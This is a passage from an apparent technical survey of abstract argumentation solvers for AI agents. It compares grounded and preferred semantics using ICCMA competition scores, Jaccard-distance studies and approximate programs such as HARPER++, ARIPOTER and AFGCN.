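The best 2025 averages were 239 for skeptical stable acceptance, 263 for credulous stable, 355 for credulous complete and 581 for skeptical preferred. These are much worse than the main track's averages, but each score covers a whole sequence of questions. If the format was the same as in 2023, the winner on skeptical preferred acceptance completed at least three quarters of the sequences, averaging 1.2 seconds or less per question.

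That last score is the least certain. Wallner (2026) announced in *ICCMA 2025* that the final results differed slightly from those first presented. But for this task, Scallop's average rose from 230 in the slides to 2,349 in the final rankings, which moved it from first place to last. The two programs in the track also disagreed on one case.

When a framework changes, a program can save time by keeping what the SAT solver has already learned. In 2023, Crustabri won the track this way, but mu-toksia did better when it encoded each new framework from scratch.

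### Small graphs and short deadlines

The competition frameworks may be harder than those an agent would meet. The organizers excluded anything with fewer than 100 arguments, which would rule out ABDA-NL's 77-argument version of *Popov v. Hayashi*. Many of the graphs are random or built to defeat a particular method. Järvisalo and colleagues received only one new benchmark submission in 2023, also a random generator, and called for more test cases from real uses. For now, the failure rates mostly describe artificial graphs. An agent's own rate could be much lower, or higher if an opponent can add arguments to make the graph hard.

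The 20-minute time limit, by contrast, is generous. An agent that controls a machine or answers a caller has much less time, and even the mean of 26 seconds on solved frameworks would be too slow for many uses. Large graphs account for some of that time, but the competition scores do not show how many questions a program could answer within, say, 50 milliseconds. A designer with such a deadline would have to measure this on the agent's own graphs.

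How much a 5% failure rate matters depends on what happens after a timeout. The competition's failure rates are far below the 40% limit in the earlier expected-utility example, but no result in the main track guarantees a rate below 0.4%, the limit when a timeout could injure a patient. When injury is possible, the care agent's designer could use preferred semantics only with a safe fallback, such as the grounded extension.

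## How often cheap and costly semantics disagree

Substituting grounded for preferred semantics does little harm if the two usually give the same answer. Every preferred extension contains the grounded extension, so they can disagree only about arguments that grounded semantics leaves undecided. How much they disagree depends on how many arguments are undecided and how many of these would be accepted under preferred semantics. In a graph without cycles, no argument is undecided, so the two semantics agree.

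### Distance from the grounded extension

*An Experimental Analysis on the Similarity of Argumentation Semantics* (Cerutti, Thimm and Vallati, 2020) examines whether grounded semantics approximates harder-to-compute semantics well enough. It compares the arguments accepted under each semantics in a million tiny frameworks and about 6,000 others, most of them larger.

They measure disagreement by the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of arguments in at least one of the two sets that are not in both. If grounded semantics accepts three arguments and skeptical preferred semantics accepts those three and one more, the distance is 1/4. The distance ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common. For the care agent, the grounded extension is ∅ and the skeptically accepted set is {d}, so the distance is 1.

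The table gives the average distance from the grounded extension.

| Graphs | Ideal | Preferred, skeptical | Semi-stable, skeptical | Stable, skeptical | Preferred, credulous | Stable, credulous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million graphs of up to five arguments | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Assumption-based frameworks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| ASPIC-style rules | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
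| Dense clusters | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Many stable extensions | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Erdős–Rényi | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Barabási–Albert | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Watts–Strogatz | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The last three rows use standard models of random networks. An Erdős–Rényi graph includes each possible attack with the same probability. In a Barabási–Albert graph, new arguments tend to connect to arguments that already have many connections. A Watts–Strogatz graph starts as a ring in which each argument is linked to its nearest neighbours, and the generator then rewires some links at random.

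Grounded semantics came very close to skeptical preferred semantics on both sets of graphs built from rules, which are probably the most like an agent's own. On the ASPIC-style graphs, the average distance between the two rounded to 0.00. This is probably because arguments with contradictory conclusions usually attack each other in these graphs, as in the symmetric graphs discussed earlier, where the two semantics agree. The police fraud program also has mutual attacks between contradictory conclusions, so skeptical preferred semantics might have changed few of its verdicts. Credulous acceptance was very different on the ASPIC-style graphs, with a distance of 0.48.

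Agreement was much worse on the dense clusters, the graphs with many stable extensions and the Erdős–Rényi graphs. Cerutti and colleagues also found that the graph features most useful for predicting the distance included the share of attacks that lie on no cycle and the number of clusters in which every argument can reach every other.

Some of the averages need careful reading. The grounded extension is always a subset of the arguments that stable semantics skeptically accepts, so a distance of 1.00 between them means that the grounded extension was empty in nearly every graph. This happened with the dense clusters and the Watts–Strogatz graphs. The distance from an empty set is 0 if the other set is also empty and 1 otherwise, so the averages in these two rows are really percentages of graphs:

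- In about 92% of the Watts–Strogatz graphs, even credulous preferred semantics accepted nothing. The good agreement there mostly means that no argument was defensible.
- In about 74% of the dense-cluster graphs, the ideal extension contained at least one argument although the grounded extension was empty. The low figure for credulous stable acceptance, 0.13, arises because most of these graphs have no stable extension.

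The harder semantics often gave similar results. The average distance between the ideal extension and the skeptically accepted arguments under preferred semantics was at most 0.02 on six of the eight sets, 0.07 on the Erdős–Rényi graphs, and 0.15 on the graphs with many stable extensions. The difference consists of arguments that, like the care agent's d, belong to every preferred extension but not to the ideal one, so such arguments were rare in most of these graphs. Credulous acceptance under preferred and semi-stable semantics differed by at most 0.02 on every set. Cerutti and colleagues therefore suggest that a program for preferred semantics could often replace one for semi-stable semantics, which is harder to compute.

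### HARPER++

Thimm turned the idea into a program, HARPER++, which computes only the grounded extension. Delobelle, Mailly and Rossit (2024), in *Raisonnement Approximatif pour l’Acceptabilité des Arguments en Argumentation Abstraite*, give its rule:

- If the grounded extension contains the argument, answer yes.
- If the grounded extension attacks the argument, answer no.
- If the argument is undecided, answer yes to a credulous question and no to a skeptical one.

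All four of the care agent's arguments are undecided, so under preferred semantics HARPER++ would get one credulous question wrong by accepting c and one skeptical question wrong by not accepting d.

The ICCMA competition has a heuristics track for programs like this. They have 60 seconds per question and are allowed to give wrong answers, and their score is the number of questions they answer correctly. The table compares HARPER++'s scores, out of 322 questions, with those of the best program on each task in ICCMA's 2025 rankings.

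| Task | HARPER++ | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| Complete or preferred, credulous | 225 | 304 |
| Semi-stable, credulous | 214 | 303 |
| Stable, credulous | 178 | 310 |
| Preferred, skeptical | 304 | 306 |
| Semi-stable, skeptical | 295 | 296 |
| Stable, skeptical | 189 | 307 |
| Ideal | 299 | 301 |

The rule works well for most skeptical questions because an undecided argument is usually part of a conflict that the extensions settle in different ways, and "no" is correct if even one extension leaves the argument out. HARPER++ answers "yes" to a credulous question about such an argument without checking whether any extension includes it.

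Skeptical stable acceptance is the exception, largely because every argument counts as skeptically accepted when a framework has no stable extension. In that case, HARPER++ still returns "no" for every argument outside the grounded extension.

### The always-no baseline

A score of 304 out of 322 is less impressive if most of the correct answers are "no". Järvisalo and colleagues published the counts of yes and no answers for the 2023 competition, which used 329 frameworks with one question each. The "No" column gives the score of a program that always answered no.

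| Task in 2023 | Yes | No | HARPER++ correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete or preferred, credulous | 153 | 161 | 220 |
| Semi-stable, credulous | 129 | 168 | 196 |
| Stable, credulous | 120 | 195 | 187 |
| Preferred, skeptical | 32 | 271 | 300 |
| Semi-stable, skeptical | 42 | 245 | 274 |
| Stable, skeptical | 140 | 167 | 196 |

On skeptical preferred acceptance, always answering no would have been right on 271 of the 303 questions with known answers, or 89%. HARPER++ was right on 99%. The other four programs in the track scored between 228 and 271, so none did better than always answering no. On credulous stable acceptance, HARPER++ did worse than always answering no.

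If the share of "no" answers was the same in 2025, always answering no would have scored roughly 274 to 288 on skeptical preferred acceptance, depending on how many answers were known. HARPER++ scored higher, at 304, but most of that score would have required no reasoning about the framework.

The same baselines show how naive semantics would have done. Because the organizers did not ask about self-attacking arguments, naive semantics with the credulous rule would have answered yes every time and agreed with preferred semantics on 153 of 314 questions, or 49%. With the skeptical rule, it would have answered no almost every time and scored close to 89%, even though it ignores the direction of attacks.

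### What happened to the undecided arguments

The 2023 figures also show how many arguments grounded semantics left undecided. On skeptical questions, HARPER++ never wrongly answers "yes", so it gets every "no" right. Subtracting the "No" column from its score therefore gives its correct "yes" answers, which number 29 on all three skeptical tasks. On credulous questions it never wrongly answers "no", so subtracting the "Yes" column gives its correct "no" answers, which number 67 on all three tasks. The grounded extension therefore contained 29 of the 329 arguments in the questions and attacked 67, leaving the other 233 (71%) undecided.

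For most of these arguments, the programs in the main track established what the other semantics would do:

| Semantics and rule | Undecided arguments with a known answer | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred, skeptical | 207 | 3 (1%) |
| Semi-stable, skeptical | 191 | 13 (7%) |
| Preferred, credulous | 218 | 124 (57%) |
| Semi-stable, credulous | 201 | 100 (50%) |

Replacing skeptical preferred semantics with grounded semantics would have changed whether the agent accepted an argument in 3 of 303 cases. Replacing credulous preferred semantics with grounded semantics would have done so in 124 of 314. In these tests, the choice between skeptical and credulous acceptance mattered far more than the choice between grounded and preferred semantics.

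However, the credulous figure counts all 124 kinds of argument that the agent could defend, and an agent that acts on one preferred extension would accept fewer. For example, the care agent's a and b are both credulously accepted, but no extension contains both.

The skeptical figure, by contrast, makes the difference look too small. Of the 218 undecided arguments in the third row, 94 belong to no preferred extension, like the care agent's argument for withholding treatment. An agent that computed preferred semantics could rule these out, while an agent that computed only grounded semantics could not distinguish them from the other 124. The competition does not count this as a disagreement on skeptical questions, because the correct answer is "no" for both groups.

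The distinction matters for programs that present alternatives. Cerutti and colleagues mention CISpaces, a prototype for intelligence analysts that uses preferred extensions as coherent views of the collected evidence. In most cases, an analyst could learn from the grounded extension what these views share, but not how they differ.

### The choice of questions and graphs

The organizers also left out arguments without attackers. Every semantics based on complete extensions accepts these, so including them would have raised the measured agreement. Real frameworks may contain many such arguments. Most questions in the fact-checking graphs of Han and colleagues, for instance, had no attacks.

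No program solved 26 of the questions from 2023 about skeptical preferred acceptance, so the count may miss some disagreements. Grounded semantics appears to have left all 26 arguments undecided. If every preferred extension contained all of them, grounded semantics would have missed 29 of 329 (about 9%) instead of 3 of 303 (about 1%). That is unlikely because acceptance was rare among the solved cases, but designers are most likely to fall back on grounded semantics for the unsolved graphs.

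The mix of graphs also affects the result. In 2023 the organizers drew up to 25 frameworks from most of their 14 sources. One source was a generator designed to produce large grounded extensions, which help HARPER++. Another used graphs of real traffic networks, whose links have nothing to do with arguments. Apostolakis and colleagues added two more generators in 2025. The average distances that Cerutti and colleagues found range from 0.00 to 0.75 for skeptical preferred acceptance alone, so a different mix could give a very different overall rate.

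Even for one graph, how much two semantics disagree depends on the measure. Suppose a framework has 200 arguments, of which grounded semantics accepts none and skeptical preferred semantics accepts one. The Jaccard distance is 1, the maximum, but the two agree about 199 of the 200 arguments. Unlike the Jaccard distance, the competition's measure counts agreement about which arguments not to accept. This is partly why grounded semantics looked so bad on the dense clusters in one study while HARPER++ did so well in the other.

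Neither measure reflects how an argument is used. Suppose the care agent's four arguments are part of a framework with 96 others, all of which grounded semantics accepts or rejects. Grounded and skeptical preferred semantics then agree on whether to accept 99 of the 100 arguments and disagree only on d, which determines what the agent tells the family. Their disagreements always involve unresolved conflicts, where the agent's values are most likely to affect its decision, but an average over randomly chosen arguments gives these conflicts no extra weight.

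### Better guesses about undecided arguments

Several programs keep HARPER++'s answers for the arguments that grounded semantics settles and are designed to improve on its guesses about the rest. Delobelle and colleagues developed one of these programs, ARIPOTER, in two versions. The first accepts an undecided argument if the number of arguments it attacks is sufficiently larger than the number that attack it. The second gives every argument a score of 1/(1 + the sum of its attackers' scores) and accepts an undecided argument if its score reaches a threshold.

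For the care agent, a and b each score 0.62, c scores 1/(1 + 0.62 + 0.62) = 0.45, and d scores 1/(1 + 0.45) = 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5, the program accepts a, b and d and rejects c, which matches credulous acceptance under preferred semantics.

Delobelle and colleagues tested the programs on 9,460 random graphs with 10 to 100 arguments and on 107 difficult competition graphs. The table gives the programs' accuracy under preferred semantics.

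| Program | Random graphs, credulous | Random graphs, skeptical | Competition graphs, credulous | Competition graphs, skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARPER++ | 42% | 98% | 75% | 97% |
| ARIPOTER, counting attacks | 83% | 98% | 79% | 97% |
| ARIPOTER, scores | 93% | 98% | 79% | 97% |

The scores greatly improved credulous answers on the random graphs but helped much less on the competition graphs. The figures also use whichever threshold worked best on each set, which a designer would not know in advance. In the 2025 competition, ARIPOTER got 222 credulous preferred questions right, three fewer than HARPER++.

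For skeptical preferred acceptance, the best threshold was 1. An undecided argument always has an attacker with a positive score, so its score is below 1 and the program never accepts it. At this threshold, this version of ARIPOTER therefore gives the same answers as HARPER++.

Neural networks can learn a rule from solved examples instead. Malmqvist, Yuan and Nightingale (2024) describe one such network, AFGCN, in *Approximating problems in abstract argumentation with graph convolutional networks*. It repeatedly combines information about each argument with information about its neighbours, then estimates whether the argument is accepted. They combine the network with grounded reasoning to improve its accuracy, for instance by including the grounded extension in the input. AFGCN won four of the six categories for approximate programs in 2021.

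Its later results were mixed. In 2023, the second version got 228 skeptical preferred questions right, well below the 271 for always answering no. A newer version, FastAFGCN, scored 298 on that task in 2025, six fewer than HARPER++. It beat HARPER++ on credulous stable acceptance, 241 to 178, but by only one question on credulous preferred acceptance, 226 to 225. So far, learning from examples has improved little on grounded reasoning for tasks where that was already accurate, and has helped unevenly on the others.

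A limited search was more useful for credulous questions. FARGO-LIMITED searches for an admissible set that contains the argument but stops at a fixed depth. In 2023 it got 283 credulous preferred questions right, compared with 220 for HARPER++ and 192 for AFGCN. When it returns yes, it has found an admissible set that an auditor can check, but when it returns no, such a set may still exist beyond that depth. An agent that relied on it would therefore sometimes overlook options it could have defended, and which ones would depend partly on the depth limit.
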